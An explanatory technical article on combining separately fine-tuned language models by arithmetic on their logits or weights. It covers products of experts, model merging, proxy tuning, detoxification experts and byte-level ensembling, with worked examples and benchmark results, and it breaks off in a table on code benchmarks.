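# Combining separately fine-tuned language models by arithmetic on their outputs or weights

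## Language models as probabilities that can be multiplied

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully, writing code or declining dangerous requests. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is called the base model or reference model. A developer who wants several of these qualities can fine-tune for all of them at once, but this is expensive, and changing the balance between them requires another training run. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a separate model for each purpose, then add, subtract or average either the scores the models give to possible next words or the numerical weights inside their networks. The separately tuned models are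 called components, and the combined system is called the composite.

Under certain conditions, fine-tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on what the tuning rewarded. Factors from different tuning runs can be multiplied together, which is the reason to expect arithmetic on separately tuned models to produce more than noise.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

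A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes the text so far and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that a token $t$ with logit $\ell_t$ gets

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

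The system draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text, including the end marker, gives the probability of the whole text. In this sense, a language model is a probability distribution over strings, which is how *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it.

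Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use this identity to justify a method of removing knowledge from a model, and every method that works on outputs depends on it. Adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities token by token, and multiplying a model's logits by a number $w$ raises its probabilities to the power $w$. In both cases, softmax renormalises the result. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and one has a logit 2 higher than the other, its probability is 88%, and doubling the logits raises that to 98%.

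### What tuning on a reward does to a model

Much fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a reward function scores each one, and training shifts probability towards the higher-scoring responses. The reward function may be a second network trained on human preferences or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

Reward on its own is a poor target. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe, the best possible model by that standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This holds even if the reward measures exactly what people want, so a better reward does not cure it. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its base. Write $p_0$ for the base model, $p$ for the tuned one and $R(y)$ for the reward of a response $y$ (everything here is for a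 given prompt). Training then maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where the second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$ is the average of $\log p(y) - \log p_0(y)$ over responses drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the tuned model favours texts to which the base gives little probability. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward has to be on offer to justify a given amount of drift.

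This objective has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, goes through the algebra. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(p) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log p(y) - \log\left(p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, turns it into one; call the result $p^*$. The objective becomes $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z$. Nothing about $p$ affects $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best model is $p^*$ itself:

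$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Perfect tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the response's reward, and then renormalises. One extra unit of reward makes a response about 7 times more likely relative to the others when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times when $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

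### From one reward to several

Now take several components, tuned from the same base with the same $\beta$ on rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Each satisfies $p_i \propto p_0\, e^{R_i/\beta}$. Anyone who holds both the component and the base can therefore recover the factor $e^{R_i/\beta}$, up to a constant, as the ratio $p_i / p_0$, without ever seeing the reward function. Suppose a user wants the model that tuning on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i$ would have produced. Putting that sum into the formula for the optimum, and replacing each exponential by its ratio, gives

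$$p_w \;\propto\; p_0 \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)^{w_i} \;=\; p_0^{\,1 - \sum_i w_i} \prod_i p_i^{\,w_i}$$

If the weights sum to 1, the base drops out and the result is the weighted product $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$. In logits, this is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, which takes one line of code. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a text-generation method on this case. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the general form, in which the weights can have any sum and the base stays in the product.

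In this derivation, $y$ is a complete response. Most systems instead apply the formula to one token at a time and renormalise at each step, which generally gives a different distribution from the product over complete responses.

The requirement of a common $\beta$ is easier to relax. If component $i$ was trained with its own penalty $\beta_i$ and the target penalty is $\beta$, its exponent becomes $w_i \beta_i / \beta$, so a component trained with twice the penalty needs twice the exponent. The exponents may then not sum to 1 even when the weights do, in which case the base model reappears in the formula. If the penalties of downloaded components are unknown, averaging their logits amounts to choosing reward weights that are also unknown.

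Real training often does not meet the other conditions. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate the penalised objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges. Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3, which use no reference model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, has no explicit reward.

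A weaker statement is always true. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a tuned model is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta \log(p_i/p_0)$, whatever its developers meant to reward. The product is therefore optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards. But an implicit reward includes everything that changed in training. If a component model picked up a bad habit, its implicit reward favors that habit just as it favors the behavior its developers wanted.

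Hamidieh and colleagues tested how much the gap matters by also training the model that the formula was meant to predict. They tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on single rewards and combined them into a composite, then compared it with a model trained directly on the combined reward by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, with one component tuned for correct answers and another on response length, the composite's accuracy came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's and its mean length within 15 tokens. The best single component could differ from the directly trained model by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. With components tuned on learned reward models, the composite achieved between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from direct training.

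The same study found two cases in which the method worked less well. On programmed rewards, such as formality or variety of vocabulary, the plain formula undershot, and more so as the number of rewards grew. The training recipes for these rewards discarded the reward's scale, so a model tuned on a mixture moved about as far from the base as a model tuned on one reward. The components' separate shifts, however, partly cancelled in the weighted average, which left the composite closer to the base. Scaling up the combined shift, by a factor that required no new training, brought recovery to between 83% and 100%. The second case involved components trained by DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of ranked answer pairs instead of the model's own output. Their composites earned about the right reward, but in only 13 of 32 combinations the composite was closer to the directly trained model,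 in KL divergence, than the untuned base was. Models with matching rewards can evidently behave quite differently. Hamidieh and colleagues tested only small models.

### Averages, products and added shifts

People speak loosely of "combining outputs", but the phrase covers three operations with very different effects.

Averaging probabilities means computing $\sum_i w_i p_i$. It amounts to picking a component at random, with chances $w_i$, and letting it supply the next token. The weighted product, $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$ with weights that sum to 1, averages the logits instead. Adding full shifts means starting from the base and applying every component's change at full strength:

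$$p \;\propto\; p_0 \prod_i \frac{p_i}{p_0}$$

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows the difference. The base model gives every token equal probability, and two component models each give 60% to a token to which the other gives 1%.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Component 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Component 2 | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Average of probabilities | 30.5% | 39% | 30.5% |
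| Equal-weight product | 14.2% | 71.6% | 14.2% |
| Full shifts added | 3.7% | 92.7% | 3.7% |

In the equal-weight product, tokens A and C each get the geometric mean of 0.60 and 0.01, about 0.077, while B stays at 0.39. These sum to 0.545, so B's renormalised probability is 0.39 / 0.545, or about 72%. With the full shifts, the uniform base cancels in renormalisation, leaving 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 each for A and C and 0.39² = 0.152 for B, which gives B about 93%. B is the most likely token under the product, although it is not the most likely under either component, because A and C each have a probability of only 0.01 under one of the components.

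A single component can rule out a token in a product but not in an average, and this is the main practical difference between the two. In the average, token A keeps at least 30% however low component 2's probability for it is. Lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces A's average only from 30.5% to 30.0%, but it reduces the geometric mean tenfold. If the probability is zero, the product is zero whatever the other components give. In the lecture notes *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, Hinton (2013) calls this a veto and warns against overconfident experts for that reason. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model's veto is only partial. A component tuned for safety can suppress a dangerous token on its own, but a badly calibrated coding component can also suppress a harmless and correct one.

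Such a combination is called a product of experts, a name from Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999). He argued that a mixture is always vaguer than its members, whereas a product can be much sharper because each expert need only enforce one constraint. In a model of sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Hinton credited the idea of averaging log probabilities to an older statistical literature on "logarithmic opinion pools" and contributed a way to train the experts together. Combinations of separately fine-tuned models are closer to opinion pools, because no training step has adjusted the models to one another.

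Hinton also gives a reason to expect the weighted product to do reasonably well. Its KL divergence from the true distribution, whatever that distribution is, never exceeds the weighted average of the components' divergences. The gap grows as the components disagree more, and is about 0.61 in natural-log units for the two components in the table. The product can still be further from the true distribution than the best component is. Chan and colleagues treat the average and the product as two members of a larger family. In their experiments on several text-generation tasks, products consistently did better than averages of probabilities.

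Choosing between the weighted product and the full shifts is harder, because both are products and both can be justified. The equal-weight product corresponds to maximizing the average of the rewards under a penalty for departing from the base model, and adding the full shifts corresponds to maximizing their sum under the same penalty. With two components, the sum at penalty $\beta$ gives the same target as the average at penalty $\beta/2$, so adding full shifts also effectively weakens the penalty, and each additional component weakens it further.

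*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) studies the same choice for panels of human experts, and its answer carries over well to language models. If all the experts formed their opinions from the same information, the geometric mean is appropriate. If they started from a shared prior and each learned something separate, the group should multiply the opinions and divide out the prior so that it counts only once. With the base model as the prior, this second rule is the formula for adding full shifts. In the paper's example, every member of a climate panel assigns a probability of 0.9 to some event, each because of private evidence that raised it from a much lower starting point. The panel's combined probability should then be above 0.9. For two experts and a prior of one half, the formula gives about 0.988. If both experts had read the same report instead, the right answer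 would be 0.9.

It matters whether two components learned different things or the same thing. If they are identical, their weighted product is the same as either component, but full addition doubles every change the component made to the base. Models fine-tuned on nominally different subjects may still have learned a good deal in common, such as an answer format or a tendency to stop early, and full addition doubles those shared changes.

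Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, tried full addition on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with one version tuned for mathematics and one for code. The composite scored 30.5 on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, compared with 24.4 for the coding component alone. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, it scored 41.2, compared with 50.2 for the mathematics component and 3.2 for the base model. With more than two components, text quality fell sharply, and the problems occurred around the token that ends a response. Compounding may be part of the reason, because if three components each make that token four times as likely as the base model does, full addition makes it sixty-four times as likely before renormalising.

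### Adding weights instead of outputs

The same arithmetic can be applied to the networks' weights. If $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ is those of component $i$, the merged network has weights $\theta_0 + \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$, which has the same form as the formula for adding full shifts in logits. For a linear model, whose output is a matrix of weights times the input, the two are equivalent because the output of the summed weights is the sum of the outputs. Kumar and colleagues use this case to connect the two families of methods, and suggest that something similar holds for real networks when each component's changes act only on its own separate set of inputs.

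Outside such special cases, adding output shifts and adding weight changes give different results, as a network with two weights shows. Let the output be $a \cdot b \cdot x$, with $a = b = 1$ in the base. One component has changed $a$ to 2 and the other has changed $b$ to 2, so each outputs $2x$, a shift of $x$ from the base. Adding both output shifts to the base gives $3x$, while adding both weight changes gives $a = b = 2$ and an output of $4x$. The extra $x$ comes from multiplying the two changes together, and a deep network has many places where changes can interact.

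Comparing the weights also does not show how the outputs will combine. Hamidieh and colleagues compared 20 components tuned on different programmed rewards. The weight changes were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions, but the corresponding changes in log probability overlapped so much that they varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did.

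## Choosing between combining outputs and combining weights

A developer's access to the models often determines which method they can use, before they consider quality. Combining outputs requires only the scores that each model gives to the possible next tokens, while combining weights requires access to the weights themselves, and the models must all be fine-tuned from the same base model.

### What each route requires

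To mix logits, the system runs every component on the text so far and combines their scores, repeating this at each step. A given position in the list of scores must stand for the same piece of text in every model. The networks can otherwise differ. Shi and colleagues mixed two models of 13 billion parameters (weights) with one of 7 billion. The components can also read different prompts. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered a large base model by adding a logit offset, the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and its untuned version. They included instruction markers only in the prompt for the tuned model, which expected them.

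Averaging weights pairs each number in one network with the number in the same position in another, so the networks need the same layers of the same sizes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why they also need to start from the same base model. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, and a layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders. Two networks trained from separate random starts may therefore learn similar features in different positions. Averaging them blends unrelated features, and performance usually collapses. Fine-tuning from the same base model keeps the features in matching positions.

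A common base also keeps the components close together. If $K$ bounds the curvature of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error that training tries to reduce, then the midpoint of two networks satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Doubling the distance between two components quadruples the damage that the bound allows.

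Two networks that behave identically can still merge badly. Shi and colleagues point to the attention layers, where the network multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged. But averaging the reversed network equally with the original sets both matrices to zero, and the layer can no longer give more weight to the earlier tokens that matter. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this, but a developer still has to test the merged network.

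### What each route costs to run

A merged network takes as much compute and memory to run as any one of its components. For each token, an output composite needs one forward pass (one run of a network) per component, plus one for the base model if it stays in the formula. The figures below are for components of 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each.

| System | Forward passes per token | Memory for weights | Time per token, one model after another |
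|---|---|---|---|
| Merged network | 1 | 14 GB | 1× |
| Two components (with base) | 2 (3) | 28 GB (42 GB) | about 2× (3×) |
| Three components (with base) | 3 (4) | 42 GB (56 GB) | about 3× (4×) |
| Five components (with base) | 5 (6) | 70 GB (84 GB) | about 5× (6×) |

Each component also keeps its own cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. Running the components on separate processors brings the delay closer to that of one model, but the developer pays for all the processors.

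Liu and colleagues timed their method on Llama 2, Meta's open model family. A directly tuned 13-billion-parameter model took 16.4 seconds to write 512 tokens on one A100 graphics processor. Their method, which ran a 13-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter models in turn, took 41.6 seconds, or 2.5 times as long. With a 70-billion-parameter base on five processors, the time rose from 55.7 to 88.2 seconds, a factor of 1.6. If time were proportional to parameter count, the factors would be 2.1 and 1.2, so the small extra models add more time than their size suggests. A pilot version that ran the three models in parallel on three processors was about as fast as the directly tuned model.

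Much of that extra computation does not affect the base model's top choice, which the offset changed at only 14% to 25% of tokens on four benchmarks, most often early in the response. However, applying the offset to only the first few tokens did not work well, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once the offset stopped.

Low-rank adapters save memory by letting the components share one frozen base model. Each adapter stores the result of fine-tuning as pairs of thin matrices, and the network adds the product of each pair to a weight matrix of the base. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16, the thin matrices hold 0.8% as many numbers as the original. At that ratio, five components would fit in about 14.5 GB instead of 70 GB. Shi and colleagues used adapters for this purpose. The five components still need five passes, because each adapter changes the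 intermediate values throughout the network, but a processor can run them as one batch.

Developers with very many adapters can also reduce the number they keep. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) reports that clustering and merging cut 256 adapters to 10 while the system still generalised well. The study also compared merging with routing, in which a selector sends each input to suitable adapters. Routing consistently did better than merging, but it requires building the selector and keeping the adapters separate.

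Speculative decoding saves time. In its usual form, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single pass, which *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) puts at two to three times lower latency with an identical output distribution. Those figures are for a single target model. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) extends the method to composites. One component drafts $\gamma$ tokens, the other scores them together, and the system keeps or replaces each one so that the text follows the composite's distribution. If it keeps a drafted token with probability $\alpha$, and a drafting pass costs $c$ times as much as a checking pass, the expected speed-up over running both models at every token is

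$$\frac{(1-\alpha^{\gamma})(1+c)}{(1-\alpha)(1+c\gamma)}$$

The speedup factor is exactly 1 at a draft length of $\gamma = 1$, so a well-chosen draft length should never make the composite slower. The size of the speedup depends on the sizes of the models. If the system keeps 80% of drafted tokens, the factor is at most 1.2 when the two components use equal compute, but it can reach about 2.6 when the drafter uses a tenth as much compute as its partner.

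The comparison can reverse when many coefficient settings are in use. Merging fixes the coefficients in the weights, so a service that offers users twenty balances of three models needs twenty merged networks or has to rebuild them on demand. Combining outputs lets the service offer all twenty with the same three models.

### When the provider shows only part of the output

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, and may return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Log-probabilities work as well as logits for combining outputs, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels. However, Liu and colleagues found that an offset can raise a very unlikely token to the top. Their mathematics component had learned to write four hash symbols before its final answer, and the composites did so in more than 99.7% of responses. If such a token were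 missing from a truncated list, the system would not have its starting score and could not raise it correctly.

They tested what this restriction allows with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose interface gave the top five log-probabilities. The interface also began a new reply each time, so they could not feed a partial answer back in and had to limit the test to one-token answers. They used multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, after the model's reported training cutoff of September 2021. The offset came from two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one of which they had trained further on news articles, and it reweighted only the letters A to D. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The further-trained small model scored only 37.2% by itself, so a weaker model's recent knowledge helped a stronger one. But the researchers had found its training articles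 by searching for the test questions, so the gain of 2.3 percentage points is a favourable estimate.

By late 2026, even this much access had become rare among the leading commercial models:

- **OpenAI.** GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The changelog's November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention log-probabilities. Where OpenAI's interface does return them, the limit is the 20 likeliest tokens, as the source code of AI SDK, a third-party programming toolkit, records.
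- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. A user later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests which had worked until that day now failed. A reply to J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, says that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.
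- **Anthropic.** Claude has an interface for programs written for OpenAI's models. Its log-probabilities field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. The English edition, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a program that asks for log-probabilities may get no error message.

Liu and colleagues presented their method partly as a way to customise private models. For outside developers in 2026, it is mostly a method for open-weight models. Developers could also merge the weights of these models if their architecture and ancestry match. In terms of access, the method's remaining advantage over merging is that it can combine models of different sizes and families.

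### Models with different vocabularies

Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, so their scores cannot be combined token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each model into one that predicts the next byte, so that all the models share a vocabulary of 256 bytes. An English letter is stored as one byte and a Chinese character usually as three.

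The conversion must handle tokens that extend past the end of the text. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a single token for " world" and was not trained on the word split into " wor" and "ld". If the system splits it that way, the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.05%. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" about 3%. The method, ByteSampler, therefore lists every token sequence that covers the text so far, allowing only the last token to run past the end, and discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. It then adds up the probabilities of the remaining sequences that share the same next byte, so " world" counts towards "l".

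The list stays short because only the tokenizer's choices near the end of the text can still change. For random 100-character passages, the method needed 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary tokenisation. It predicted text almost as well as the original model, at 0.87 bits per character against 0.85 (lower is better). The larger drawback is that the composite writes one byte at a time. English averages about 4.5 characters per OLMo 2 token, so the composite takes roughly 4.5 times as many steps. The method works with tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, the most common kind, but not with Unigram or WordPiece.

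Hayase and colleagues then steered Meta's untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned to follow instructions and one untuned.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

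The composite beat both the large model and the small tuned model by more than 20 points on mathematics and knowledge. On AlpacaEval 2 it only matched the small tuned model, so the larger base added no measurable benefit there. In a separate test, a composite that averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models from different families beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks.

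### Merging compared with training on mixed data

A developer who has the training data can instead tune one model on a mixture, but each balance of objectives needs a new training run. With three objectives and coefficients in steps of 0.1, that means up to 66 runs, compared with three to train the separate models. If the developer needs only one fixed balance, saving training runs is a much weaker reason to combine models, and the quality of the result matters more.

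In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared mixing training data with merging models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on ten preference datasets. For merging, they trained one component on each of five groups of data, then applied 13 merging methods, including their own, RESM. For mixing, they used three ways of selecting and balancing the data. Their overall score is the average percentage gain over the starting model on the three qualities.

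| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Plain weight average | +7.4% | +0.0% |
| Reward soup | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TSVM | +13.0% | +2.5% |
| RESM | +15.0% | +3.4% |

On each of the two models Yang and colleagues tested, only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best data mixture, and only TSVM and RESM did so on both models. These two methods break each layer's weight changes into separate directions and reduce the overlap between components before adding them. None of the simpler methods that most people would try first beat the best mixture. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that merging is a good alternative to mixing data.

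The average also doesn't show where the gains came from. On Llama 3, RESM raised harmlessness by 35%, but almost all of that gain came from OR-Bench, a refusal-related test, where the score rose from 27 to 69. On the other harmlessness test, SALAD-Bench, the score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9, while the best data mixture reached 92.1. That mixture was also more helpful than any of the merged models. On Mistral, however, RESM was ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the mixture was slightly ahead on honesty. A developer with a fixed balance in mind and access to the data would do well to train the mixture as a baseline before relying on a merge.

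### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Open components from one base, one fixed balance, low running costs | Merge the weights |
| Components with one vocabulary, balance changes from request to request | Mix logits, with shared adapters if possible |
| Large untuned model, small tuned and untuned pair with the same vocabulary | Add a logit offset |
| Open models with different byte-pair vocabularies | Convert to bytes, then combine outputs |
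| Many components, each suited to different inputs | Route each input to suitable components |
| Private model that returns only its likeliest tokens | Reweight a short list of one-token answers |
| Private model that returns no log-probabilities | Neither route is open to outsiders |
| Training data available, one fixed balance | Train on mixed data and compare with a merge |

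## Carrying a small model's tuning over to a large model

Fine-tuning a large model takes much more memory and computing time than fine-tuning a small one. Proxy tuning avoids training the large model. A developer tunes only the small model, and the system adds the resulting change in its logits to the logits of a large untuned model at every token. The method works to the extent that the same tuning would have changed both models in the same way.

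### The procedure

The developer needs a large untuned model, a small untuned model and a tuned version of the small one, all with the same vocabulary. For each new token, the system does the following:

1. It runs all three models on the text so far.
2. It takes the large model's logits, adds those of the small tuned model (the expert) and subtracts those of the small untuned model (the anti-expert).
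3. It applies softmax to the result and draws a token.
4. It appends that token to the text that all three models read at the next step.

Write $\ell_L$ for the large model's logits, $\ell_S$ for the small untuned model's and $\ell_S^+$ for the small tuned model's. The composite's logits are

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_L + (\ell_S^+ - \ell_S)$$

Here is one step with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Model | Logits | Token A | Token B | Token C |
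|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, untuned | (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Small, tuned | (0, 2, 0) | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Small, untuned | (1, 0, 0) | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Composite | (1, 3, 0) | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for A by 1 and raised its logit for B by 2, so the offset is (−1, 2, 0). Adding this offset to the large model's logits raises the probability of B from about 24% to 84%.

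The same sum can be grouped differently, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on proxy tuning:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_S^+ + (\ell_L - \ell_S)$$

Now the starting point is the small tuned model, and the bracket is the difference that extra size made before any tuning. In the example the bracket is (1, 1, 0), which raises A and B equally relative to C. C therefore drops from 10.7% to 4.2%, but the odds of B against A stay at 7.4 to 1, as in the small tuned model. The large model can improve on the small tuned one only where the two untuned models differ and the large one is right.

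### From detoxification to emulated fine-tuning

The formula began as a way to stop a model from writing toxic text. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tuned one GPT-2 model, the anti-expert, on comments that at least half of the human raters had marked as toxic, and another, the expert, on comments that no rater had marked as toxic. They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added twice the difference to the logits of GPT-2 Large. Both tuned models had learned from the same kind of internet comment, so the subtraction largely cancelled their shared style and left the difference in toxicity.

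For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers drew 25 continuations and scored them with an automatic classifier. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to about 12%, and experts built on the smallest GPT-2 did as well as experts the size of the base model. When the non-toxic expert ran alone, the chance was still 46%, so tuning on clean text reduced toxicity only slightly without the subtraction. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method. With GPT-3 Ada, whose interface then returned 100 log-probabilities per token, the chance fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

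The composite lost some fluency. Its perplexity, which is higher when a reference model assigns the text lower probability, rose from 25 to between 32 and 38, although human raters judged it as fluent as plain GPT-2. To limit the loss, *DExperts* keeps only the base model's likeliest tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, before adding the offset. This keeps the offset from promoting nonsense, but it would also block useful tokens that are improbable under the base model, such as the hash symbols in the mathematics answers described earlier.

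Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, gave the formula its theoretical basis. As in the earlier derivation, the ratio of a tuned model's probability for a response $y$ to its base model's captures the effect of the reward. They take that ratio from the small pair and apply it to the large base:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p_L(y)\,\frac{p_S^+(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

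If the small model was tuned perfectly, this is exactly what perfect tuning of the large model on the same reward with the same $\beta$ would produce. The result holds for complete responses, but Mitchell and colleagues renormalise at each token, as proxy tuning does, so their method only approximates it.

They used the method to test what model size contributes at each stage of training. "Up-scaling" combines a large untuned model with a small model's tuning, and "down-scaling" combines a small untuned model with a large model's tuning. They tested three model families on 256 prompts from each of two datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness.

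Mitchell and colleagues also noted that when both untuned models give a token a tiny probability, the ratio between them can be enormous but mean very little. Ignoring the ratio for tokens outside the small tuned model's top 95% of probability reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per response, but stricter cut-offs of 90% and 80% raised them to about 0.35. Speculative decoding can speed up up-scaling, because the small tuned model usually picks the same token as the composite and can draft the text. Drafting eight tokens at a time sped up a composite with a 70-billion-parameter base from about 6 to 14–15 tokens per second.

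### Proxy tuning on Llama 2

A 2024 test by Liu and colleagues made the method well known. They added the offset between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its untuned version to the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, then compared the combined models with Meta's own chat models of those sizes. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models score far higher, but the comparisons between columns are still informative.

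| Benchmark | 7B, tuned | 70B, untuned | Composite | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

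On average, the composites closed 91% of the gap between the untuned model and the chat model at 13B, and 88% at 70B. Toxic responses fell from 70% to 0.1% at 13B and from 67% to zero at 70B. On open-ended TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the composite beat the directly tuned model, giving truthful answers more often (92.3% against 85.8%) but informative ones slightly less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages some of a model's knowledge, while applying an offset preserves it.

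The averages, however, overstate the method's benefit. At 70B, the share of the gap closed ranges from 53% on GSM8K to 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA, and the figure above 100% offsets weaker results in the average. The untuned models are also a very low baseline, because they often fail to address the question. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the 70B gap. For a developer who already has that model, the relevant figure is the gain from adding the other two networks, which on GSM8K was 9 of the 29 points separating the 7B and 70B chat models.

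For code, they usually added nothing. The expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on general code, then on Python. The scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

| System | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
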